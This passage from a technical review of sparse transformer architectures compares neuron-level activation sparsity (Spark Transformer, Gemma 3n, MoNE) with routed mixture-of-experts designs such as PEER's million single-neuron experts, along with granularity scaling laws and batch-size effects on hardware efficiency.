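They also prove that if the scores are independent draws from a Gaussian, the number of selected neurons will be close to k in a large enough layer. But for 13,824 neurons, the proof only guarantees, with 95% probability, that the active share is within about 24 percentage points of the target. Better evidence comes from training itself. The active share was close to 8% at the start, when the weights were random and the scores therefore Gaussian, and it stayed there throughout. The trained model's scores were still roughly Gaussian in the layers You and colleagues checked.

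### Quality and speed

The full Spark Transformer used the same training procedure and data as Gemma-2 2B, and its 0.9% loss of quality is relative to that model. It also changes attention, using a similar split to pick at most 256 earlier tokens for each token to attend to. Early in training, the attention change alone slightly improved on Gemma-2, and adding the sparse feed-forward layers made the result slightly worse. Selecting neurons therefore slightly reduces quality, and the attention change makes up for some of the loss.

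In runs a sixth as long as the full training, two simpler ways of making Gemma-2 sparse, switching to ReLU and applying top-k without the split, raised the training loss much more than the Spark feed-forward layer did. Chong You and colleagues were surprised that the split improved quality as well as saving computation. One possible reason is that the split allows 50% more neurons with the same number of parameters.

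With both changes, the model needs 2.5 times fewer FLOPs per token at a context of about 8,000 tokens. According to the paper's cost formulas, the change to the feed-forward layers alone would reduce FLOPs by a factor of roughly 1.6, because it leaves the cost of attention unchanged.

The gains in speed are smaller. Skipping the inactive parts made the model generate text 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core CPU and 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on an Nvidia T4, a modest GPU. Most of the gain came from the feed-forward layers for short prompts and from attention for long ones. On a 4-core CPU with a prompt of 4,096 tokens, each generated token took 86 milliseconds, compared with 141 for Gemma-2. All these figures are for generating one sequence at a time, which is when skipping the loading of weights helps most.

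Developers also can't easily convert an existing model to this design, because the layer differs too much from a standard gated one, so they have to train from scratch. You et al. tested only one size of model, 2B. A larger model might spread a layer's scores over several chips, in which case they propose that each chip send the others the mean and variance of its scores. This would take little communication, but the 2B model didn't need it.

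### How training affects sparsity

Developers choose the level of sparsity in Spark Transformer, but in a model without top-k, sparsity depends on the architecture and training. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how these factors affect sparsity in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

This method counts a neuron as inactive if leaving it out makes little difference, so it also works for smooth activation functions. In each layer, it drops the neurons that contribute the shortest vectors to the output, using cut-offs that give every layer the same relative error. It then raises that error until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 1% higher. The active share is the fraction of neurons that remain. At this setting, average scores fell by only 0.16 points on commonsense tests and 0.30 points on reading comprehension.

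In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of neurons counted as active was 61% smaller with this measure than when every nonzero activation was counted. Many neurons that fire therefore contribute almost nothing. The measure also gave a better trade-off than keeping a fixed number of neurons in every layer, which suggests that some layers need more neurons than others.

The effect of more training data depends on the activation function. Luo and colleagues fitted these curves for the active share, A:

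ReLU: A = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

SiLU: A = A₀ − c ÷ D^α

D is the amount of training data, A₀ is the limit that the active share approaches, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each model, with c and α positive. As D grows, ReLU models activate fewer neurons and SiLU models activate more. Training a SiLU model on more text therefore makes it less suited to skipping neurons. The active share also keeps changing after the loss has nearly stopped falling.

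The model's shape also affects sparsity. Luo and colleagues tested nine ratios of token-vector width to number of layers in ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters. The active share rose steadily with the ratio up to about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. Deep, narrow models are therefore sparser, but the most extreme ones were unstable in training and performed worse. The best results came from ratios between 74 and 282, and they recommend the low end of that range, where the active share is smallest.

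They then trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on nearly 800 billion tokens. The fitted limit on its share of active neurons was 6.48%, and it generated text 4.1 times as fast when inactive neurons were skipped. But the sparse version ran on PowerInfer and the dense version on llama.cpp, so some of the difference may come from the software.

Two studies disagree about whether ReLU hurts quality. Luo and colleagues found that ReLU and SiLU performed about equally well. Averaged over five model sizes, ReLU scored 54.6 on commonsense tests against 54.9 for SiLU, and 42.2 on reading comprehension against 41.6. A study by You and colleagues found a large loss of quality when Gemma-2 was switched to ReLU. Their model was larger and they compared training loss instead of test scores, so the results may not conflict directly. If Luo and colleagues are right, developers could simply use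 ReLU, and much of the case for elaborate ways to restore sparsity would disappear.

### How many activations ordinary models can lose

Szatkowski and colleagues asked how much sparsity existing models tolerate without any retraining. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, all dense models with smooth gated layers. For each token they kept the largest values in a layer, enough to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which the model kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks. They applied this test to neuron activations, to gate values, and to "all inputs", meaning the entries of the vectors that go into each of the three weight matrices:

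| Model | Neuron activations | Gate values | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 17% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% | 59% |

Ordinary models can thus work without roughly half to three-quarters of their neurons for a given token, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B worked without 84%. This is a lot for models not trained to be sparse, but less than the 92% in Spark Transformer.

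Turning that tolerance into savings is harder. In Gemma 3 27B, dropping 74% of the neurons after computing their activations saves only about 25% of the layer's work, and dropping 53% based on the gate values saves about 35%. Dropping 66% of all inputs saves about 66%, because it reduces the work in all three matrices. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore recommend dropping inputs as the most practical method that needs no training. This mostly isn't neuron selection, though, because the layer still computes an activation for every neuron, using an incomplete version of the token's vector. Neuron selection could save more, but in these models it would need an accurate predictor.

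Tolerance also varies between tasks, so a predictor or threshold tuned on one kind of text may drop too many neurons on another. The speed-ups are also modest. Szatkowski and colleagues put them at 1.3 to 1.5 times, against up to 4 times for speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. They see activation sparsity and speculative decoding as complementary.

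In the table, larger models seem to tolerate more sparsity, whereas Luo and colleagues found that size made little difference. This may be partly because their comparison stops at 1.2 billion parameters. Their SiLU models became slightly sparser with size, with the active share falling by 2.7 points, while in their ReLU models it rose by 1.7. Differences in width-to-depth ratio don't seem to explain the trend in Gemma 3. The ratio is 87 for the 27B model and 44 for the 1B model, and Luo and colleagues' results for ReLU imply that the higher ratio should make the 27B model less sparse.

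### Neuron selection in released models

At least one widely available family of models selects individual neurons. Google released Gemma 3n in 2025 in two sizes, E2B and E4B. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Gemma3n*, lists activation sparsity among the models' new features. Szatkowski and colleagues link this feature to Spark Transformer.

Gemma 3n uses neuron-level sparsity in only some of its layers. In the larger model, the first 10 of the 35 layers have a sparsity of 95% and the other 25 have none, according to Google DeepMind's *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B*. Each layer has 16,384 neurons, so a sparse layer keeps about 820 of them. The smaller model follows the same pattern, with 10 sparse layers out of 30, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma3n E2B*. Several MoE models instead keep their first layers dense.

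In the larger model, the sparse layers leave about 27% of all feed-forward neurons inactive for a given token. If the software computes every gate value before selecting neurons, it could avoid at most 63% of the work in the sparse layers, or about 18% of the feed-forward work in the whole model.

Google also releases models with routed experts. Its 2026 family, Gemma 4, includes both dense and MoE models, according to Google DeepMind.

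## The case that the two are one design

If an expert can be as small as a single neuron, routing to experts looks like the same operation as selecting neurons. Both fit the same weighted sum, but whether the two designs also converge in practice is an open question. Some researchers shrink experts until each holds one neuron. Others start from ordinary models and find that routed experts use only some of their neurons for a given token, or that a dense layer behaves much like a large pool of tiny experts.

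### Finding 16 experts among a million

PEER (parameter-efficient expert retrieval) takes fine-grained mixture-of-experts to its limit by shrinking each expert to one neuron. In *Mixture of A Million Experts*, Xu Owen He (2024) built a layer with 1,048,576 such experts. Expert i has an input vector **u**ᵢ and an output vector **v**ᵢ. Given a token's vector **x**, it computes f(**u**ᵢ · **x**)**v**ᵢ, where f is the activation function, exactly as a neuron in an ordinary layer does.

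The router is the obstacle, because scoring a million experts one by one would take far more computation than running the few neurons it selects. Krajewski and colleagues had already seen performance get worse at 4,096 experts.

PEER solves this with product keys, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a different kind of layer. Each expert has a key, separate from **u**ᵢ, and the layer looks for the keys that best match a query. It never has to score them all:

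1. A small learned network turns the token's vector into a query, which the layer cuts into two halves, **q**₁ and **q**₂.
2. The layer stores two lists of 1,024 sub-keys, each half as long as the query. Joining any sub-key **c** from the first list to any sub-key **c′** from the second gives the key of one expert, so there are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 keys.
3. The layer takes the dot product of **q**₁ with every sub-key in the first list and keeps the best 16. It does the same with **q**₂ and the second list.
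4. The score of a full key is **q**₁ · **c** + **q**₂ · **c′**, so the layer can score the 16 × 16 = 256 remaining pairs by adding numbers it already has. It keeps the best 16 pairs.
5. A softmax turns the 16 scores into weights, and the layer adds up the outputs of the 16 experts with those weights.

This finds the true best 16, not an approximation. Suppose a key belongs to the best 16 overall, but its first half is not among the best 16 in the first list. At least 16 other sub-keys in that list then score higher. Joining each of them to the same second half gives 16 keys that all beat the original one, so it can't have been in the best 16 after all. The same argument works for the second half. (Ties don't matter, since tied keys are equally good.)

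In a smaller example, each list has three sub-keys and the layer keeps the two with the highest scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in the first list and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, the layer keeps 0.9 and 0.7 from the first and 0.8 and 0.3 from the second. Adding one score from each list gives the four pairs totals of 1.7, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0. The top two, 1.7 and 1.5, are also the two highest of all nine possible pairs.

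For the full pool, the search takes 2,048 half-length dot products (equivalent to 1,024 full-length ones) and 256 additions. Scoring every key would take 1,048,576 full-length dot products, about a thousand times as many.

PEER runs this search eight times for each token. Each run, or head, has its own query network, but all eight share the same sub-keys and experts. The layer sums their outputs, so each token gets a small feed-forward layer of 8 × 16 = 128 neurons (fewer distinct ones if two heads pick the same expert). That is 0.012% of the pool, whereas Kimi K3 uses 1.8% of its experts for each token. With token vectors of width 1,024, the pool would hold about 2.1 billion weights, and each token would use about 262,000 of them.

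Finding the neurons still takes more arithmetic than using them. The eight heads compute 16,384 half-length dot products to choose 128 neurons, and each chosen neuron then takes one dot product and one weighted addition.

The shortcut also restricts the keys. Each sub-key belongs to 1,024 experts, so if training moves one expert's key, it also moves the keys of up to 2,046 others. The vectors **u** and **v** can still differ freely from expert to expert.

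### PEER's results

Xu Owen He compared four kinds of model at two training budgets, 6 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each kind, the test covered a range of model sizes, with larger models seeing fewer tokens so that the total computation stayed the same, and then took the best size. The MoE baseline had 128 experts, each as wide as the dense layer. The other baseline was Lample and colleagues' product-key memory, which retrieves fixed vectors instead of neurons. These are the perplexities (lower is better) on C4, the web text used for training, and on the Pile:

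| Model | C4, smaller budget | C4, larger budget | Pile, smaller budget | Pile, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 | 24.55 | 18.19 |
| MoE, 128 full-width experts | 21.41 | 17.12 | 23.26 | 17.41 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 | 20.49 | 16.34 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 | 19.01 | 14.99 |

PEER also had the lowest perplexity on the three other datasets at both budgets.

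The closest comparison is with product-key memory. Both layers had 1,048,576 entries and eight heads. The memory layer retrieved 32 entries per head and PEER 16, but a PEER entry consists of two vectors, so each token used 256 vectors in both. A memory entry always outputs the same vector, scaled by its retrieval weight, while a PEER entry also responds to the token. Xu Owen He credits this difference for PEER's advantage, but PEER's entries also hold twice as many parameters in total, which may explain part of the advantage.

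A million experts would be little use if the layer used only a few thousand of them. PEER normalizes the queries across each batch to spread them out, and has no penalty for uneven use. Every expert received some weight on the validation text with this normalization, compared with 99.8% without it. Use was still uneven. The measured distance from even use was 1.06, which (assuming natural logarithms) is equivalent to using a third of the experts equally and the rest not at all. Without the normalization it was 1.52, equivalent to using about a fifth.

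The results are weaker evidence about expert size than they seem. PEER replaced the feed-forward layer in only one block, in the middle of each model, and the MoE and memory baselines did the same. The larger compute budget was 1/500,000 of the 10²⁵ FLOPs at which Krajewski and colleagues predict the greatest gains from fine-grained experts. More importantly, none of the baselines was a fine-grained MoE, although DeepSeekMoE had come out six months earlier. A layer with experts of, say, 64 neurons might have matched or beaten PEER.

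The ablations also don't show whether single neurons make better experts than small blocks. With 128 active neurons throughout, perplexity fell from 23.47 with 16,384 experts to 22.55, 21.47 and 20.64 as the pool quadrupled three times. These experiments show that a bigger pool helps and that product keys make one usable, but they add parameters while keeping every expert at one neuron. Answering the question would take a comparison of the two at equal total size.

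Retrieving more neurons per token also helped, from 32 up to 512, with diminishing returns and growing memory use.

### After PEER

Developers haven't adopted pools this large. Even Kimi K3, with 896 experts per layer, has less than a thousandth as many as PEER. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) cite the size of the router and the delay in sending tokens between devices to their experts as reasons to keep experts much larger than single neurons.

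*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) uses a low-rank router instead of product keys to choose among as many as 100,000 single-neuron experts. The router compresses the token's vector, then uses the shorter vector to score every expert. With 100,000 experts, compressing the vector from width 1,024 to 256 cuts the router from about 102 million weights to 26 million. Unlike product keys, this router gives every expert its own key, but it still has to score all of them. It also trained better than a full router, even though a full router can represent everything a low-rank one can.

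Much of the later work selects single neurons without enlarging the pool. In Google's Spark Transformer, a small part of each neuron's weights predicts whether the neuron will matter. The Spark Transformer paper suggests calling such a layer a "Mixture of Minimum Experts", with each neuron as an expert and its predictor vector as the router. On this description, Spark and PEER differ mainly in scale. Spark scores every neuron in a layer, so the computation for its search grows in proportion to the layer's size. In PEER, doubling both lists of sub-keys doubles the number of dot products but quadruples the number of experts.

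### Selecting neurons inside routed experts

Cheng and colleagues combine the two approaches in one layer, which they call MoNE. They start by taking an ordinary gated expert apart. For each neuron, let g be its gate value, **w** the vector it uses for the second dot product, and **v** the vector it writes. The expert's output is then:

g₁ × (**w**₁ · **x**)**v**₁ + g₂ × (**w**₂ · **x**)**v**₂ + …

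This has the same form as an MoE layer. Each neuron is a tiny expert that computes (**w** · **x**)**v**, and its gate value plays the part of the router's weight. An existing expert therefore already contains a neuron-level router, and MoNE uses it:

1. The ordinary router picks a few experts for the token.
2. Each selected expert computes all its gate values.
3. It keeps the neurons with the largest gate values, ignoring sign, typically a quarter of them.
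4. It computes the second dot product and the output for those neurons only.

MoNE's second choice, which selects neurons within an expert, needs no new routing weights and sends nothing between devices because it happens inside the expert. Suppose each of an expert's three weight matrices has N parameters. An ordinary expert uses all 3N. A MoNE expert that keeps a quarter of its neurons uses one full matrix and a quarter of each of the other two, or N + N/4 + N/4 = 1.5N, so MoNE can run twice as many experts with the same number of active parameters.

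In models with 925 million parameters and 64 experts per layer, Cheng and colleagues first halved the active parameters in the MoE layers while keeping the number of selected experts at four. The average score on their benchmarks rose from 45.0 to 45.7. Keeping a random quarter of the neurons, instead of choosing them by gate value, gave 42.8, so the gate values identify useful neurons.

Running twice as many experts, to match the ordinary MoE's active parameters, gave MoNE reported gains of one to two points. Adding a penalty that evens out the use of neurons within each expert raised the average further in some models.

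These gains depend heavily on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. WNLI has only 71 questions with two possible answers each, and the ordinary MoE models all scored below the 50% that guessing would give. In the smallest comparison, the WNLI score rose from 40.9 to 52.1, a difference of eight questions. The published averages also omit one of the ten tests, ARC-Challenge, judging by the individual scores. Averaging the nine tests other than WNLI gives a more modest picture:

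| Total parameters | Active parameters | Ordinary MoE | MoNE | MoNE with neuron balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 925 million | 290 million | 43.9 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| 925 million | 310 million | 44.7 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| 925 million | 330 million | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| 2.81 billion | 550 million | 49.8 | 51.4 | 51.0 |

In the smaller models, the differences are mostly under a point and don't always favor MoNE. The larger model does improve, but neuron balancing no longer adds to the gain. Without WNLI, the model with half the active parameters scores 43.8, compared with 43.9 for the ordinary MoE and 41.0 for random selection. MoNE thus seems to reduce active parameters with little loss in performance, but the evidence that it produces better models is weaker.

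At equal active parameters, MoNE generated text at almost exactly the same speed as the ordinary MoE. Training with neuron selection raised the median gate value in the first layer from 0.20 to 0.28, and in the last layer the median reached 2.70. The experts had fewer nearly idle neurons, since the model had to learn with only a quarter of them running.

### How sparse existing experts are

MoNE builds neuron selection into training, but many neurons also contribute little in models trained without it. Cheng and colleagues found that three existing MoE models kept most of their performance with only the top 30% of neurons in each selected expert. Szatkowski and colleagues set a stricter limit of a 1% loss in accuracy and studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts. They found that its experts tolerated at least as much sparsity as comparable dense layers, and that some experts tolerated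 much more than others in the same layer.

In the broadest survey, *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight MoE models with 1 billion to 400 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons in each selected expert by activation, set the lowest to zero, and found the highest sparsity at which each model kept 95% of its average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks. That sparsity ranged from 26.5% in the smallest model, Granite-1B-A400M, to 90.8% in the largest, Llama-4 Maverick.

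Neurons in shared experts mattered more than neurons in routed ones. When Park and colleagues kept the shared expert intact in two large Qwen3.5 models, less than 2% of the neurons in the selected routed experts were enough to stay above the 95% threshold. They estimate that reaching the same sparsity by routing alone would take about 50 times as many experts, which would make uneven expert use and routing collapse much harder to prevent.

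The estimate uses Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which selects 8 of 256 experts for each token. Each expert has 1,024 neurons, so 8,192 routed neurons run per token, and 2% of them is about 164. Splitting every expert into 50 pieces would give 12,800 experts of about 20 neurons each, and selecting 8 of those would also run about 164 neurons.

That matches the number of active neurons, but as in the eight-neuron example, the router can't choose them individually. The finer router can only select eight fixed groups of 20. If the useful neurons are scattered across groups, 50 times as many experts won't be enough, unless training the finer model from scratch groups those neurons together.

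The 2% figure calls for caution, because a model that keeps 95% of its score has still lost a noticeable amount. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fixed-threshold version of the method cut the average score from 70.9% to 68.2% with 57% of neurons inactive. That model would fail the 1% standard of Szatkowski and colleagues. Guessing also earns between a quarter and a half of the marks on most of these benchmarks, which makes it easier to keep 95% of the score.

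Switching off 98% of the routed neurons in the same model lowered the score only to 65.7%. A few routed neurons may produce nearly all of the routed experts' useful output. Or the five benchmarks may depend little on the routed experts, in which case a test of rare facts or long calculations could give a very different result.

Some of the idle neurons are also idle for every token. Park and colleagues examined one expert in the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, keeping 5% of its activations over 2,048 samples of Wikipedia text. Of its 512 neurons, 284 were never among those kept, while fewer than ten were kept more than 2,000 times each, against an average of 235. One could delete neurons that never matter without any selection scheme. Among the other 228, about 26, or 11%, were active at a time. So the active neurons in this expert did vary by token, but the selection was less extreme than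 the 95% sparsity suggests. These results cover one expert and one kind of text, so they can't show how common this is.

All three studies found that a router leaves a good deal of sparsity unused inside the experts it picks. Routing and neuron selection are therefore not interchangeable at the block sizes developers use now. They can work together, with the router choosing the experts and the neurons' activations then determining which neurons to use within them.

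### Experts hidden in dense layers

Boix-Adsera asks whether dense layers already behave like mixtures of experts, hypothesizing that an MoE layer with far fewer active neurons can closely reproduce the output of a feed-forward layer in a trained transformer.

Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that a token's vector is roughly a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose this holds exactly, with k directions per token, and that the directions are almost at right angles to each other. Then a simple MoE can approximate any linear function of the token's vector. Each direction gets one expert, a single neuron that measures how much of that direction is present and writes what the function would output for that amount. The router picks the k experts whose directions occur in the token.

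In the simplest case, every token is one of d perpendicular directions, and the layer only has to copy its input. The MoE needs one active neuron per token, while a dense layer needs at least d neurons because together they must be able to produce every direction. Boix-Adsera extends the result to some nonlinear functions, using somewhat larger experts.

Without sparse inputs, the argument fails. Take inputs from a Gaussian distribution that spreads equally in all directions. Any one selection of experts can read only as many directions as it has active neurons, and it loses whatever the token contains in the others. Boix-Adsera proves that, for such inputs, an MoE with fewer than d/2 active neurons can't even copy its input accurately, unless the number of possible selections grows exponentially with d. (The proof covers routers that weight all selected experts equally.)

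This contrast can be tested in an experiment with a built-in control. Boix-Adsera recorded the inputs and outputs of the middle feed-forward layer in three small dense models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, for about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Boix-Adsera then trained two kinds of student network to reproduce the outputs: a narrower dense layer, and an MoE with 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts plus a shared dense part with as many neurons as the router selects.

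On the real inputs, the MoE students reproduced the layer better than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, some matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. As a control, Boix-Adsera replaced the inputs with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and the same correlations between entries, and the advantage almost vanished. The MoE students' much larger pool of neurons was the same in both conditions, so the advantage also depends on the structure of the activations.

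The experiment also gave some support to shared experts. In the Pythia-70M test with 256 active neurons, a student with only routed experts left 3.0% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Making half of the active neurons shared cut this to 2.3%. A router could in principle imitate shared neurons by selecting the same experts every time, so the difference probably arises because routers are hard to train.

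Counting active neurons leaves out the router, which is large here. The dense layer in Pythia-410M has 4,096 neurons and about 8.4 million weights, while a router for 100,000 experts has about 26 million, all of which are used for every token. The student is therefore useful for studying the dense layer, but replacing the layer with it would slow the model down. With 10,000 experts, the router is about a third of the size of the original layer, which leaves more room for savings.

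The result also doesn't show that the dense layer's neurons fall into groups. The student trains its own neurons from scratch, up to about 49 times as many as the original layer has, so a good match means only that the two compute similar outputs. The evidence covers one layer in each of three models, all under half a billion parameters, and measures error in the layer's output, not the effect on the model's predictions. Still, the result offers an explanation for why MoE layers work so well in place of dense ones, and it connects that explanation to the sparse directions researchers use to interpret models.

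### What still differs at one neuron

Shrinking each expert to one neuron removes the difference in block size, but not the difference in what triggers the selection. PEER selects an expert by comparing the token with the expert's key, while the neuron responds to the token through a separate reading vector, **u**. PEER can therefore select a neuron that barely responds to the token, or skip one that would respond strongly.

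Suppose f is ReLU and the search retrieves a neuron with a weight of 0.6. If **u** · **x** is −1, the neuron outputs zero. Another neuron might have a dot product of 5 but never run, because its key didn't match the query. Selecting by activation would have picked the second neuron and skipped the first. The first neuron's weight is also wasted, since the weights in each head add up to 1 and the other 15 neurons have only 0.4 to share.

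The schemes fall along a range:

| Scheme | What selects a neuron | When a selected neuron adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Exact top-k by activation | Its complete activation | When few neurons in the layer respond |
| Spark Transformer | One of the two factors in its activation | When the other factor is near zero |
| MoNE | Its gate value, inside an expert the router has chosen | When the other factor is near zero |
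| Product-key memory | Its key score, which also sets its weight | When its weight is small |
| PEER | Its key score, separate from its response | When its response is near zero |

Training should bring keys and responses closer together, because a head that retrieves neurons that don't fire predicts worse. But nothing in PEER's design guarantees this, and the published usage figures don't show whether it happens, because they count an expert as used if it received any router weight, whether or not its neuron fired.

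PEER could avoid the mismatch by using each expert's key as its reading vector. The keys would then have to be applied directly to the token's vector, and a million neurons would have to share 2,048 half-length vectors, which would severely limit what they could respond to. Product-key memory has a similar limit, since its entries have no reading vectors of their own. PEER's lower perplexity suggests that independent reading vectors are worth having, though they also double the parameters.

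A separate key can be useful because it lets a neuron respond to a broad pattern only in certain contexts. The neuron contributes only when its key matches and its own response is strong. Neurons in larger routed experts work the same way, except that all the neurons in an expert share one key. In Boix-Adsera's ideal construction the two conditions coincide, since the router selects an expert exactly when the direction that expert reads is present. How close real models come to this depends on how sparse their inputs are.

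One result with larger experts suggests that the two signals carry different information. Park and colleagues gave more active neurons to the experts with the highest router weights, while keeping the total fixed. This should have helped a lot if a high weight meant that a token needed more of an expert's neurons, but it raised average accuracy by at most two percentage points.

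## Where they part on efficiency: quality, hardware and batch size

Two designs that share a formula can still produce models of different quality for the same money. The difference depends on whether finer selection keeps improving quality and whether real hardware can skip the computation that a scheme leaves out.

### How fine experts should be

Krajewski and colleagues' scaling law predicts steady gains from smaller experts, limited only by the computation the router needs. Tian and colleagues instead found that, at every training budget, the loss fell and then rose as the experts got smaller. They started with 64 experts, two of them active, and split them in steps until they had 512 with 16 active, keeping the computation per token the same. The loss was lowest at a granularity of about 12 in their units, or about 24 on Krajewski and colleagues' scale, where each expert's hidden layer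 is about a sixth as wide as the token's vector.

Much of the conflict disappears when both papers' granularities are converted to a common scale. On that scale, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to granularities from 1 to 16, and Tian and colleagues tested 4 to 32. Finer experts helped in the range that both covered, but the results disagree above it. Krajewski and colleagues' law puts the best granularity for large models at 32 or 64, whereas the optimum that Tian and colleagues found stayed about the same as the training budget grew a hundredfold. Tian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget, which Krajewski and colleagues did not.

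The curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. Tian and colleagues measure efficiency as leverage, which is the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the computation the MoE model needs. For a budget of 10²² FLOPs and 3.1% of experts active, their fitted law comes to:

leverage = 21.1^(0.444 + 0.117g − 0.0167g²)

Here g is the base-2 logarithm of granularity in their units. (They don't state the bases of their logarithms, but base 2 for granularity and base 10 for computation reproduce their published results.)

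| Granularity, Tian and colleagues' units | Granularity, Krajewski and colleagues' units | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 24 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 32 | 7.2 |
| 32 (beyond the tested range) | 64 | 6.5 |

Choosing a granularity of 16 or 32 instead of 24 lowers leverage by about 1%. The share of active experts matters more. By the same formula, halving that share from 6.2% to 3.1% raises leverage from 5.2 to 7.2, about the same gain as raising granularity from 4 to 24. In the experiments, the loss kept falling as the share shrank to 0.8%, the lowest that Tian and colleagues tried. This fits what developers have tended to do since DeepSeek-V3, which is to add experts instead of splitting them further.

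The best granularity also depends on how evenly the router uses the experts. When Tian and colleagues cut the weight of the balancing penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, the optimum moved to between 6 and 8 in their units, or 12 to 16 on the other scale. Small experts give the router more choice, but they lose that advantage if it keeps selecting the same ones. Routing can be less precise when each expert is wide and handles many kinds of token. Tian and colleagues suggest that better balancing methods might make finer experts worthwhile.

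Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, saw the gains stop sooner. Their reference layer is 2.5 times as wide as the token's vector instead of four times, so multiplying their granularity values by 1.6 puts them on Krajewski and colleagues' scale. On that scale, loss fell up to a granularity of 6.4 and was flat or slightly worse at 12.8. The differences at that point were within the noise between runs, so a small further gain is still possible.

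None of these experiments comes near experts of one neuron, and PEER's low perplexities don't fill the gap, because its baselines had full-width experts.

### Equal parameters or equal computation

Luo and colleagues compared routed experts with neuron selection more directly, in an appendix to their study of activation sparsity. They trained MoE models and an ordinary transformer, each with about 0.1 billion parameters, on the same amount of data. They made the MoE models sparser by activating fewer experts, and the ordinary model sparser by dropping the neurons that contributed least to each token. At the same share of active parameters, the MoE models had clearly higher perplexity. Luo and colleagues conclude that forcing every token to use a fixed number of experts reduces flexibility and quality.

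The result is plausible but supports only limited conclusions, because Luo and colleagues matched parameters and data but don't report matching training computation. The ordinary model computed every neuron for every training token, while an MoE model computes only the selected experts. If training computation wasn't matched, the MoE models used less of it, and a developer could have used the difference to train with more experts or more text.

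The test also favors neuron selection at inference, because it picks neurons by their exact contributions, which a practical scheme would have to predict. A model with 0.1 billion parameters is too small to show whether the gap would persist in a large one.

An MoE model can perform about as well as a dense model with much less computation if it has more parameters in total. Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense one, with less than a seventh of the computation. But the MoE model scored only 35.7 against 48.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and it takes nearly three times as much memory to store.

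The MoE model does better per unit of computation, but in Luo and colleagues' small test the ordinary model did better per stored parameter. Which comparison matters depends on whether computation or memory is scarce.

### A batch of 64 tokens

Servers process tokens from many users together in batches. A GPU takes much longer to read weights from memory than to apply them to one token, but in a batch it can read them once and apply them to many tokens.

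Suppose a batch has 64 tokens, the selection for each token is independent, and every neuron or expert is equally likely to be chosen. If 8% of neurons are active for each token, the chance that no token uses a given neuron is 0.92⁶⁴, or about 0.5%, so the batch uses about 99.5% of the neurons. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts, the chance that no token uses a given expert is 0.9375⁶⁴, or about 1.6%, so the batch uses about 98% of the experts. Under either scheme, the GPU must read nearly all the feed-forward weights.

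If the router sends each of 64 tokens to 8 of 128 experts, each expert receives an average of 64 × 8 ÷ 128 = 4 tokens. All of an expert's neurons process the same tokens, so the software can handle them in one dense multiplication.

If each token in a batch of 64 individually selects 8% of the neurons, each neuron gets about five tokens. On average, two neurons have only 64 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.4 tokens in common, so they share no block that the GPU could process together. The software can either compute each neuron separately, which is slow on a GPU, or compute every neuron for every token, which takes 12.5 times as much arithmetic as necessary.

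The same assumptions give these figures for other batch sizes:

| Tokens in the batch | Share of neurons the batch needs | Share of experts the batch needs | Tokens in common, two neurons in one expert | Tokens in common, two neurons selected individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 49% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 99.5% | 98% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 512 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 32 | 3.3 |

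A batch of 64 is also inefficient for MoE models, because they read about sixteen times as many feed-forward weights as a dense model with the same number of active parameters. They are more efficient with larger batches. At 4,096 tokens, each expert in the example processes 256 tokens, enough for arithmetic to take up most of the time, and the MoE layer does a sixteenth of the arithmetic needed to run all its experts.

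A real batch would need fewer weights than the table suggests, because real selections are neither independent nor uniform. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, and some neurons fire far more often than others, as in the expert that Park and colleagues examined. Neurons that tend to fire together would also have more tokens in common, but to take advantage of that, the software would have to store and select them as a group, which turns them into an expert.

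### One user at a time

A phone or laptop usually generates text for one person, so it processes only one token at each step. Neuron selection therefore no longer needs a common block, and the software can skip an inactive neuron by not reading its weights.

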